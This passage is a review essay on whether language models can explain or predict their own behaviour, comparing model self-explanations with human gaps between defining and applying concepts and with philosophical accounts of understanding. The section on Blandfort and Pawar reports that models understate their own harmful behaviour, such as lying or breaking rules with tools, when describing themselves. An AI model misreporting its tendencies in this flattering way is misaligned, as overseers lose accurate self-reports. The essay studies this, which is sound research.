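In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 learned little from correct explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) reports more success with a narrower kind of explanation, in which models classify a text and then name the word that mattered most to their decision.

To make training examples, they hid each word in turn and measured how much less probable the model's original label became:

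influence of a word = *p*(label with the word) − *p*(label with the word hidden).

Suppose a model gives "I hate waking up early" a 95 per cent probability of being negative, but only 40 per cent when "hate" is hidden. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. If no other word has more influence, the correct explanation is "hate".

The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations mixed with ordinary instructions. They counted an explanation as *faithful* if hiding the word it named changed the model's label. When the models labelled text as positive or negative, the share of faithful explanations rose from 12 to 30 per cent for the smaller model and from 14 to 26 per cent for the larger one. Training on correct labels without explanations made almost no difference.

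These scores look low because the test is strict. If hiding "hate" had lowered the probability from 95 to 60 per cent, "hate" might still be the most influential word, but the label would stay negative and the explanation would fail. Even the explanations the researchers constructed for training passed only 34 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one.

The researchers also had models explain a label by blanking out the important word or by changing one word to reverse the label. Faithfulness rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of three classification tasks, three explanation styles and two models, and fell in the other three. Training in one style also improved faithfulness in the others, which suggests that the models learned more than a set phrasing.

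However, naming an influential word is much easier than stating a rule. "Hate" would be a sensible answer for almost any model that judges the feeling in a text. To show that a model has learned about its own decisions, we would want to know whether its explanations identify the words that matter to it better than those that matter to another model. Doi and colleagues compare each model's explanations with that model's own labels, so their results don't settle this.

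### When a true description would fit any model

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made that comparison for models' predictions of their own behaviour. One test measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They asked the model to predict these rates, then correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line with each other, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

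They used nine tests, covering matters such as bias, lying and breaking rules while using tools. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with and without reasoning. These are the average correlations:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, asked about AI in general | 0.16 |
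| Exact test questions, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The same questions, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| What other models predicted about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

Asking about AI in general worked at least as well as asking a model about itself. Each model also made predictions after seeing the exact questions. These correlated only slightly more with its own behaviour (0.27) than with that of other models (0.25).

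A model's self-description is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that it would change if the model's behaviour were different. Suppose that most assistants give way to objections in 40 per cent of legal questions and 10 per cent of arithmetic questions, and that a model predicts these rates for itself and is nearly right. If it would have made the same prediction after training that reversed its behaviour, it has described assistants in general, and the prediction is accurate only because the model is typical.

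Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn what assistants are like from text about assistants, while little in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. This would explain why several models describe themselves in similar ways. Models also tended to understate harmful behaviour when answering about themselves, compared with their answers about a generic agent. A statement such as "I would not lie" may combine a prediction about assistants in general with an adjustment that makes the model look better.

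The tests differ in how much a model needs to know about itself to predict its own behaviour. The same academic subjects tend to be hard for most models, so a model that correctly predicts its weak subjects may only know which subjects are hard in general. Models behave very differently from one another in long tasks with rules to follow, so failing to predict that behaviour is stronger evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge. However, the models saw only the start of each task and may have struggled to foresee the rest.

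After the researchers accounted for other models' average behaviour, predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. This is slight evidence that the predictions reflected something specific to the model. The correlation could come from self-knowledge, or from reading the questions in a way that happens to differ from the other models' average.

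The researchers also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests, and the training changed the behaviour itself. For example, a model may learn to say that it gives way 30 per cent of the time while the same training reduces the rate to 20 per cent, so its statement partly describes its earlier behaviour.

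Blandfort and Pawar think that a rate across many situations may be especially hard to report, because the network never represents it while answering any one question. This can't be a general obstacle to stating dispositions, because a function such as *x* + 14 also governs many separate answers, and GPT-3.5 could often define such functions after learning only their outputs. Perhaps it succeeded because it already had a short, familiar description of the pattern. There is no such description for a tendency to give way more in law than in arithmetic.

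These results limit what we can learn by asking a model to describe its dispositions. But a model's predictions about itself are not beliefs about how a concept should be applied, so the results don't show that its judgments about particular applications are generic too.

### Teaching by statement and testing on use

Training can also start with a statement. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on examples in which it refused requests for help with body parts, such as an infected ear, but gave advice on objects, such as a broken chair. The researchers left some body parts out of the examples and added statements that the model should give advice about some of the omitted ones. They rephrased each kind of statement in 200 ways.

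A model that generalised from the examples would refuse to advise on the missing body parts, while one that followed the statements would help. The statements did push the model towards helping, raising the log-odds of starting the answer with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" by an average of 0.58. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise in probability from 1 to 3 per cent, but their own formula gives a rise from 1 to only about 1.8 per cent. With either figure, the model would nearly always refuse.

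The researchers also added correct statements about body parts and objects that did appear in the examples, to show the model that such statements were reliable. Adding them didn't increase the effect, which was 0.42. In a second experiment, on predicting the sex of teachers in different countries, larger models, with up to 175 billion parameters, responded only a little more to statements than smaller ones. These models are old, and newer ones may make better use of their training data. But the results show that statements can affect a model's dispositions and still be far too weak to control them.

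### When definitions contradict examples

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a language model definitions that sometimes contradicted the examples it was trained on. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about many of them, covering facts such as sex, nationality and occupation. The training data also included definitions of which person each string stood for, and half of these were false. For example, a false definition might identify "xyz" as Socrates, while an answer placed xyz in Britain.

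For each string, the researchers held out one question for testing. Compared with having no definition, a true definition improved the model's answers and a false one made them slightly worse. False definitions therefore had some influence even though the model's examples contradicted them, but they didn't determine its answers.

The researchers then asked the model directly for the name behind each string. The model gave the name in the definition less often when the definition was false than when it was true. It never gave the name of the person the examples described.

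The examples may not have contained enough information to identify the person "xyz" stands for, so the model's inability to name him is not necessarily a divergence between how it uses "xyz" and what it can say about it. The researchers had deliberately made the dates vague, and many of the 4,000 people would fit a description such as "a male British actor born in the nineteenth century", so a model could reasonably learn those facts without knowing the name.

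A definition's influence also depended on its source. Each definition began with a random tag, and in the main experiment one tag always marked true definitions and another always marked false ones. The model learned to rely more on new definitions with the first tag, without being told what the tags meant. In a variant where the tags were right 95 per cent of the time, it relied more on false definitions with the first tag than on true ones with the second. Whether the model follows a definition or conflicting examples therefore depends partly on its experience with similar definitions.

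The model learned well from definitions that gave the string first and the person second, but very poorly from definitions in the reverse order. Someone who reads that Cleopatra is "xyz" can normally infer that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Krasheninnikov and colleagues connect the model's failure to earlier findings that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model can thus be trained on a definition many times and still be unable to apply it when the defined word comes first.

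### How far each kind of training carries over

Training a model on examples can teach it to state the rule correctly, most readily when the rule has a short description that the model already knows. It doesn't do so reliably. GPT-3, for example, labeled examples perfectly but gave false explanations. Training on statements can also change how a model applies a concept, but the changes were small where the examples conflicted with the statements. These experiments show that a model can apply a different rule from the one it states, but most used models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how often this happens in current models.

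None of them gives an invented concept word a definition that its examples contradict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close, but they used names for individual people rather than concepts that have to sort new cases. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a method that could help. It adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers for that word, using texts that show a concept. One of its concepts is brevity, taught with texts that average 90 words, compared with the model's usual 787.

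Researchers could teach a model the invented word "glorp" using short answers as examples, and also train it on texts that define a glorp answer as one of at least 1,000 words. They could then ask the model for glorp answers, ask it what the word means, and have it judge whether unlabelled texts of different lengths, including its own, are glorp answers. They could also teach it other invented words only by example or only by definition, to see how well each method works without a conflict.

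If the model wrote short answers but still defined glorp as long, it might only be repeating a sentence from its training. If it also judged that short texts were not glorp, it would be applying the word one way and believing it should be applied another way. If it judged that they were glorp, the examples would have shaped its judgments as well as its writing, and only its stated definition would conflict with them.

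## Whether people diverge in the same way

The potemkin argument depends on two claims about people. The first is that people who define a concept correctly can also use it, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands the concept. The second is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few structured ways, so a short test can catch all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues assumed both claims without testing them. Psychologists have long studied how people's definitions relate to their use of concepts, and their results cast more doubt on the first claim than on the second.

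### People who know what an even number is

Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, asked adults to sort things into familiar categories that have exact definitions. Some of them classified 798 as an odd number, and they often denied that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, were triangles. People made these errors with and without time pressure and at various levels of education, even if they could fully state the category's membership rule. Unlike Burge's patient, who didn't know that arthritis affects only the joints, these people knew the definition that their answers contradicted.

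According to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*, Lupyan ran 13 variations of three experiments with 1,117 people in the United States and India, most of whom he recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some variations spelled out the numbers or coloured individual digits, which helped rule out misreading. Lupyan's explanation is that people represent 798 as more similar to odd numbers than they do 400. Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, although only the last digit determines whether a number is odd or even.

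The third experiment was about a contest open only to grandmothers, in which every contestant had an equal chance of winning. According to *Even or odd* (Barncard, 2013), people tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild. Both women were grandmothers, so their ages and numbers of grandchildren should not have mattered.

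Someone who defines "even" correctly but calls 798 odd passes the definition test and fails to apply the concept, just as the models did. So a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, because it doesn't guarantee that they can apply the concept. But a teacher could repair the test by adding a question about 798, because people who get it wrong seem to do so for similar reasons. Their errors are structured, as the potemkin argument requires.

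These errors look more like a standing tendency than lapses of attention. A sizeable minority also said that 400 is more even than 798, and this belief predicted how they treated other categories, including grandmothers. When Lupyan asked people about their mistakes, Pacific Standard reports, only one admitted making one. Others explained that some numbers are more even than others. But Lupyan's results don't show how often the same person would call 798 odd if he asked her ten times.

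GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote "soft" and then answered that it did not rhyme with "out". A person who defends her answer about 798 gives a verdict that matches her application, though both conflict with her definition. This may be a real difference between people and the model, or it may only show that people don't like to admit carelessness to someone who is paying them.

### Grading examples of an exact concept

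People also rank the members of exact categories without misclassifying them. *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) compared ordinary categories, such as fruit and vehicle, with supposedly exact ones, such as odd number, even number and female. In the first experiment, participants rated some members of every category as better examples than others. In the second, participants were faster to confirm that the better examples belonged. In the third, the researchers first asked new participants whether membership was a matter of degree. Those who said it wasn't, for categories such as odd number, still gave graded ratings.

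These people did not necessarily believe one thing about odd numbers and do another. Someone can rate a penguin as a poor example of a bird without doubting that it is a bird. *Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* describes ratings of this kind, in which people judged 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 to be "evener" than 34 or 106. According to the paper, people who have to make a mathematically absurd judgment may bring in other considerations, such as how common a number is or how easy it is to calculate with.

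*Middle School Students' and Mathematicians' Judgments of Mathematical Typicality* (Walkington, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for this explanation. Participants rated numbers and shapes on how common each is in everyday life and on how likely a conjecture that holds for it is to hold for others. Mathematicians distinguished clearly between the two. An equilateral triangle, for example, is familiar but has special properties that most triangles lack. Middle school students gave similar ratings for both questions. A graded rating can therefore reflect how people interpreted the question, and Lupyan's misclassifications are better evidence of a gap between definition and use.

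The ratings may still help explain the misclassifications. Armstrong and colleagues outline a theory in which people have a concept and a separate procedure for identifying its instances, though they also argue that lists of features can't describe concepts in general. On such a theory, I might know that a grandmother is a parent's mother and still pick one out by her grey hair. People would then also have separate mechanisms for explaining a concept and applying it, and Queloz and Beckmann's contrast between people and models would be a matter of degree.

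### Breaking a rule that is in view

A person might misapply a concept because she doesn't think of the definition at the time. Allen and Brooks (1991) gave people an explicit rule and found that earlier examples still influenced their sorting. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, describe that experiment and report several of their own.

In one version of the task, an imaginary animal is a "Builder" if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it is a "Digger". People practised the rule on eight drawings and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal differed from a practice animal in one feature, and in some cases this put it in the other category. The rule gives the right answer for all the new animals, but Allen and Brooks found that people were slower or less accurate when the new animal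 belonged to a different category from the practice animal it resembled.

Thibaut and Gelaes point to two other differences between these groups of animals that earlier researchers had also noticed. Animals with all three features of a category, which are the easiest to classify, were always in the same category as their twins. Anyone who checked the features in the order of the rule needed only two checks to classify an animal that was in the same category as its twin, but always needed three if it was in a different one. The effect might therefore have had nothing to do with memories of earlier animals.

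They reran the task with comparable animals and the rule on a sheet of paper in front of the participants throughout. In one experiment they changed the spots, and in another the body shape, which a separate group had judged to leave the twins looking more alike. The percentages of errors on the new animals were:

| Feature changed | People | Same category as twin | Other category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
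| Spots | 24 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Body shape | 20 | 3 | 45 | 24 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically reliable, so much of the original effect may have come from how Allen and Brooks chose their animals. But in the second experiment, people misclassified nearly half of the animals that closely resembled a practice animal from the other category. They made almost no errors on the other new animals, so they weren't simply guessing. Their scores varied more than they would have if everyone had been equally prone to err, so the resemblance probably misled some people much more than others.

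This resembles interference in a language model, where other mechanisms outweigh a reliable one. The participants had the right rule and could follow it on most animals, but they still classified many of the rest by resemblance. However, they had instructions to answer as quickly as possible, and nobody asked them to check their answers against the sheet. If they had corrected themselves when given time, that would be evidence that they rejected their own applications of the concept. If they had then repeated the errors under the same conditions, that would be a divergence in the full sense.

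### Verdicts that change between sessions

People don't always apply less exact concepts consistently. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students were consistent about clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture. They often changed their minds about cases in between, such as bookends, and also disagreed with one another about them.

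Most of these changes are not divergences, since someone who accepts bookends as furniture on Monday and rejects them on Thursday has no stable judgment that her use of the word could conflict with. But the changes are not random across items. Hampton reanalysed the data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a "yes" largely followed how typical the item was. He attributed the exceptions partly to unfamiliar items and to associations irrelevant to membership.

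The incoherence test that Mancoridis and colleagues gave to language models also compares two answers about the same item, so we need to know how often people would change theirs. As an invented example, suppose a person accepts borderline items half the time and clear members 98 per cent of the time. Between two sessions, she would change half of her verdicts on the borderline items and about 4 per cent on the clear ones. If a fifth of the items are borderline, she would change 13 per cent of her verdicts overall, compared with the models' 11 per cent rate of conflict, so a rate of this size needn't be strange.

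However, the models had chosen their own examples. A person asked for five examples of furniture will probably start with chairs and tables, and we would expect her to recognise them as furniture a week later. Concepts also differ in how many borderline cases they have. Inconsistency is easier to excuse when judging whether a man's worry about his girlfriend's phone shows naive cynicism than when judging whether "out" rhymes with "soft".

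### Sorting well without being able to state the rule

People can also apply a rule better than they can describe it. In experiments on *artificial grammar learning*, which the psychologist Arthur Reber began in the 1960s, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letters can come next. They then learn that there were rules and judge whether new strings follow them. They typically do better than chance, although most can't state the rules.

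Reber concluded from this that people learn abstract rules unconsciously. Critics reply that people may learn only fragments, such as which pairs of letters often occur together. Someone who accepts strings that contain familiar pairs can sort many correctly without having learned the rules. She would fail to state the experimenter's rules because she never followed them, but she might describe how she did sort the strings quite well if asked about pairs. Sherburn and colleagues faced the same difficulty when GPT-3 labelled inputs correctly but couldn't state the intended rule.

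Even if the knowledge is truly unstated, that alone isn't a divergence. A person who says "it just looked right" has no belief about the rule, so her sorting can't contradict one. But these experiments show that in people, too, the ability to apply a concept and the ability to explain it can develop separately.

### Coherent misconceptions or separate pieces

The best support for the claim that human misunderstandings are few and structured comes from research on how students learn science. Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, distinguishes an isolated false belief from a *flawed mental model*, a set of wrong assumptions that fit together. Blood circulates in two loops, one of which goes through the lungs to collect oxygen, but about half of the participants in her studies thought that blood gets its oxygen in the heart and travels round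 the body and back in a single loop.

A student with the single-loop model gives consistently wrong answers to many questions, and a researcher who has identified the model can predict the student's answers to new ones. A keystone requires this predictability, since a question about where blood picks up oxygen will identify everyone who holds that model.

However, Chi also describes how students can take in correct statements without changing their model. They may read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs and assume that the blood delivers oxygen there, as it does elsewhere in the body. They could repeat the sentence in an exam and still misunderstand the system. Similarly, physics students can learn the equation relating force to mass and acceleration while still believing that a thrown ball contains a force. Teachers are familiar with students who state a concept correctly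 and apply it wrongly, and a correct definition is poor evidence of understanding even when a student's misconceptions are coherent.

The education researcher Andrea diSessa doubts that novices usually have such coherent models. In his view, called *knowledge in pieces*, they have many small ideas drawn from experience, such as the idea that more effort produces a greater result. Different situations bring different ideas to mind, so a student might explain one problem correctly and another wrongly, even though a physicist would regard them as the same problem. This student seems much more like a language model whose answer depends on the surrounding words.

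The disagreement affects how long a test has to be. When people had only four possible interpretations of "haiku", two poems were enough to identify the correct one. But suppose a student may or may not hold each of ten wrong ideas, and each affects different questions. Then there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and a test needs at least ten questions to rule out all ten ideas. If diSessa is right, human misunderstandings may still be predictable, because people share much of the experience that produces them, but asking for a single definition is very unlikely to reveal them all.

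In one of Chi's studies, five of eight students with the single-loop model of blood circulation had acquired the correct one after reading a text on the subject and explaining it to themselves. This doesn't show whether they started with a coherent model or a loose collection of ideas, since the text could have corrected either one piece at a time. A better test would be to give students problems with the same underlying structure and different surface details. A student with a coherent model should make the same mistake throughout, while a student with a loose collection of ideas should change her answer as the details change. Students could also have coherent models in some subjects and loose collections of ideas in others.

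### What a fair comparison needs

We can't tell from these percentages whether people misapply concepts less often than models do, because researchers can raise or lower the error rate by choosing different items. Thibaut and Gelaes's participants misclassified 24 per cent of the new animals in one experiment, which is close to the 27.5 per cent of examples that the models in the potemkin benchmark misclassified. But participants misclassified only 8 per cent in the other experiment, which used the same rule but changed a different feature of the animals.

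Researchers should therefore give people and models the same items in the same form. Allen and Brooks found no influence from earlier examples when they replaced the drawings with written lists of features. A language model that reads such a list may be doing an easier task than a person who sees the animal. The items should include both unusual and familiar cases, and researchers shouldn't choose items because people or models are known to fail them.

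People and models also need comparable time to think, as a model's generator and validator do. Seconds don't convert exactly into words of reasoning, so it would be best to test both groups with little time and with plenty. Both should also have a chance to revise their answers, with and without the definition in view, to distinguish errors they correct on reflection from errors they defend.

A model that judges its own poem in a new conversation doesn't remember writing it, but a person who wrote a poem five minutes ago does. Researchers should therefore have people judge their work after a delay, mixed with other people's. They should also track each person's answers, to distinguish a few people who always call 798 odd from many who occasionally make that mistake.

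The researchers would then ask each person and each model to define a concept, sort and produce examples, and judge the results. The experiment that gave people and models the same problems about cause and effect did not have them define concepts or judge their own answers.

The evidence doesn't yet establish that the gap is smaller in people than in models, or that it follows a different pattern. Typical examples and misleading resemblances often cause people's errors, and similar influences seem to affect models, as when a model follows the word "a" or a plausible conclusion instead of what the context or the grammar requires. People and models may differ most clearly in how they treat their own answers, since GPT-4o readily rejected what it had just produced, while Lupyan's participants mostly stood by their answers. But GPT-4o was answering a direct question about two words, while those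 participants were explaining answers that a researcher had already treated as mistakes.

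## What divergence implies for saying that a machine understands

Whether the ABAB poem counts against GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme depends partly on why we are asking. Queloz and Beckmann begin with a doctor who asks a language model about a puzzling patient. The model suggests an unusual diagnosis, and she has to decide how far to trust it. They think she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is only repeating medical language.

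### The argument from trust

The doctor would have trouble doing without the word "understanding". A mathematical description of the network won't help her tell a good diagnosis from an absurd one, because it applies equally to both. If she calls everything the model does pattern-matching, she still has to separate pattern-matching based on the causes of disease from pattern-matching based on which words tend to occur together. Benchmark scores are too coarse, since two models can both score 95 per cent when only one of them relies on shortcuts. She might look up how the model did with similar patients, but to know which patients are similar, she needs to know what disease this one has, which is what she asked the model.

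So the doctor has to ask about the process that produced the answer: whether the diagnosis would change if the relevant causes changed, whether it would stay the same if irrelevant details in the case notes changed, and whether it fits the model's output about treatment. Queloz and Beckmann point out that each of these questions corresponds to some philosophical account of understanding, so the doctor is using the concept again under another name. They call this the *reintroduction argument*.

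Researchers can sometimes answer such a question. Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked it to name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The woman's symptoms had activated a feature for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits another possible diagnosis.

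### Deflationists

Deflationists can accept that the doctor needs to tell good processing from bad and still deny that any of it is understanding. One reason is how models learn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Stevan Harnad compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. According to *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Luciano Floridi regards a model's output as syntax that has no meaning until a human reader supplies one.

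Their best reply to the reintroduction argument is that we trust many things that understand nothing. A barometer measures air pressure, and we rely on it without thinking it understands the weather. When we say a person understands something, we also imply that if she can explain it, she can probably do it. This implication fails in the ABAB case, so the word "understands" may mislead the doctor more than it helps her. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation* takes a similar practical approach, letting users inspect a model's conditions of use and the evidence behind its claims without granting that the model understands anything.

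Queloz and Beckmann are too quick to say that the deflationist has conceded the debate. "Follows the causes of disease" supports only some of the inferences that "understands" supports. They also want to drop the inference from being able to explain something to being able to do it, and they allow that the concept that returns may only be a descendant of the old one. The remaining dispute is mostly about a word, because both sides would have the doctor look for the same facts about the model.

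A cruder argument is that language models can't understand anything because they only predict the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the *redescription fallacy*. The argument mistakes the goal of a model's first stage of training for a full description of what the trained model does, and it leaves out later training with other goals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest position on which claims about a model's mental states are acceptable if they are metaphysically undemanding. Presumably this would allow the claim that a model can tell which words rhyme, but not the claim that it enjoys rhymes.

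### Indifferentists

*Indifferentists* think that we needn't worry about how a model works as long as it gives the outputs we want. Their position is strongest when they have a theory of when to trust an output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) offers one called *computational reliabilism*, on which we are justified in accepting an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if nobody can see how the algorithm works. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) gives four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

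Evaluating a diagnostic model might mean checking its answers against confirmed diagnoses, varying irrelevant details in the notes, recording how it does in the clinic and having specialists review it. Medicine often relies on treatments before anyone knows how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

Looking inside the model doesn't entirely solve the doctor's problem of similar cases either, because she would have to know whether a circuit that researchers found with other patients is also at work with this one. But if she knows something about the process, she knows where to expect failures. The film-review classifier that relied on actors' names did well on ordinary reviews, and a tester who didn't suspect the names would have had little reason to swap them. Reliabilists have to decide which variations to test,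 and evidence about how a model works helps them choose.

### Understanding as predictive compression

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain why people have the concept of understanding. We want to know whom to trust and whom to learn from, so we look for *robust competence*, the ability to succeed in varied and unfamiliar situations. We can rarely observe this ability directly. It is quicker to find out whether someone has a mental model of the subject, an internal representation that preserves how the subject's parts depend on one another. Understanding is one source of robust competence among several. Achilles, for example, was formidable in battle mostly because of his strength and reflexes.

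On their definition, a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it to predict and compress data. Prediction makes compression possible, because anyone who can predict something doesn't need to store it separately. If *L* is the length of a description, a mental model *M* compresses the data *D* when

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*) < *L*(*D*),

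where *L*(*D* | *M*) is what we still have to record once we have the model.

One of their examples is a record of whether it rained in each hour of the day, which takes 24 bits. Suppose we discover that rain always comes in a single six-hour band, at most once a day. The band can start at 19 different hours, so there are 20 possible days, including a dry one, and 5 bits are enough to distinguish them. This saves 19 bits a day, so if the rule takes 190 bits to write down, using it makes the total shorter for any record longer than ten days.

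Not all compression shows understanding of the subject. Kepler used the structure of planetary motion to compress Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten those records by abbreviating common words, but this would use only the structure of the notation. The same distinction applies to definitions. Books define the ABAB rhyme scheme in much the same words, so a language model can learn to produce the definition from how people write about rhyme, even if it hasn't learned which words sound alike.

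A good explanation is therefore only a fallible sign of understanding. It works well for people because they find it hard to explain a subject consistently without a mental model of it. Queloz and Beckmann also look for accurate predictions, success on hard cases, good answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. Patterned errors are a weak sign. A model that labels "blue" and "glide" as rhymes because both end in "e" makes regular mistakes, but they reflect the structure of spelling rather than rhyme.

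If a system explains a concept well but keeps applying it badly, and also fails the other tests, this account implies that it has modelled texts about the concept rather than the concept itself. A system that applies the concept well but explains it badly has a much stronger claim to understanding. A chess grandmaster can understand a position without being able to say what she sees in it. Queloz and Beckmann describe many neural networks as having *opaque understanding*, in which accurate predictions come from something too complex to state. Training that rewards only accuracy doesn't push a network towards a version it could teach. We might trust such a system without being able to learn much from it.

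*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a system that only memorises its training data understands nothing. It separates whether language models understand language from whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

The compression definition doesn't settle whether GPT-4o understands rhyme, because GPT-4o also judged "out" and "soft" correctly. If a good internal representation of sound produced that verdict, GPT-4o seems to understand rhyme to some extent. But the definition also requires the representation to help with prediction, and it didn't help GPT-4o find the last word of the line. The polyphonic account is clearer here because it requires sound circuitry to control the output in question.

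### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways researchers can be unfair to models. *Auxiliary oversight* is assuming that a model must lack an ability because it fails a test meant to measure it. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from ours.

They define *performance* as how well a system's behaviour meets some standard, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can fall short for reasons unrelated to competence. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as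 well as people or better.

A model's answer can also depend on how long it computes. One experimental model can repeatedly refine its internal state before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds of refinement it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", without receiving any new information.

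Millière and Rathkopf think that a general procedure for addition is real competence even if no person adds that way, but that a huge table of memorised sums is not. This point does little to weaken the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues, who fault models for wrong answers, not unfamiliar methods. The charge of auxiliary oversight is more serious, because their definition of potemkin understanding makes no allowance for anything that might have interfered with a model's performance.

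### When the defence becomes unfalsifiable

Competence concerns ideal conditions, so someone defending a machine's competence can always attribute a failure to conditions that weren't ideal, as Kripke's dispositionalist can. Millière and Rathkopf try to limit this defense. They count a task's demand on a model as genuine if it lowers performance, and as auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question.

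Researchers can easily disagree about whether a model's failure shows that it lacks an ability. Language models do well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they do worse when researchers scramble the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without tools. But a critic could say that keeping track of which letter follows which is part of seeing this analogy. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the failure originates in parts of the system that play no role when it succeeds. This would make the dispute empirical, though researchers often don't know enough about the mechanisms to check.

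The defence becomes unfalsifiable when its supporters identify the obstacle only after each failure and have no other evidence that it exists. They should name the suspected obstacle beforehand and say what would remove it. If neighbouring lines led GPT-4o to write "soft", it should produce a real rhyme when those lines change. If it lacked time, it should produce one with the same lines once it has room to write out its working. If none of the predicted improvements appears, supporters should give up the claim.

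*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a case in which intervening on a model's mechanisms failed to correct its errors. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B clinical cases written by physicians, some of which involved a hazard. Its written answers detected only 45.1 per cent of the hazards, yet a classifier trained on its internal activations would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2 per cent of the time. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and describes the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. The subtraction doesn't make sense, because one figure is about ranking pairs of cases and the other is the share of hazards detected. The failed interventions are more telling, and anyone who still thinks the model has the competence needs to propose another intervention that would reveal it.

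Sceptics can make their view unfalsifiable in the same way if they attribute every success to a shortcut or to similar examples in the training data. They should say in advance which change to the task will make the model fail.

### One case on eight accounts

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same machine can count as understanding on an account based on its abilities but not on one based on its internal representations. A model might, for example, define an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, keep writing lines that break it, and correctly say each time that the lines don't rhyme.

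| Account | Does it understand ABAB? | In what respect? | What would change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief as a pattern of dispositions | In between | It defines and judges as a believer would, but doesn't write like one | Its lines begin to fit the scheme |
| Responsibility to a standard | It has the concept but hasn't mastered it | The standard applies to its lines, which break it | Nothing makes the model answerable to the standard |
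| Potemkin understanding | No | None, since one wrong application is enough | We read its interpretation from its verdicts instead of its lines |
| Polyphonic understanding | Not when writing, perhaps when judging | Sound circuitry may control its verdicts | Its verdicts turn out to depend on spelling |
| Predictive compression | Probably to some degree | It seems to represent which words sound alike | It misjudges hard pairs such as "cough" and "though" |
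| Competence under ideal conditions | Undecided | Its verdicts are evidence of competence that its writing may hide | Its lines do or don't improve when the suspected obstacle is gone |
| Deflationism | No | None, though its verdicts may be reliable | For Harnad, a connection between its words and the world |
| Computational reliabilism | The question doesn't matter | We can rely on its verdicts but not its lines | New evidence about how reliable each of them is |

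All eight support much the same advice to an editor deciding whether to publish the model's poems unread, because none gives her a reason to rely on the poems.

### Which inferences are safe

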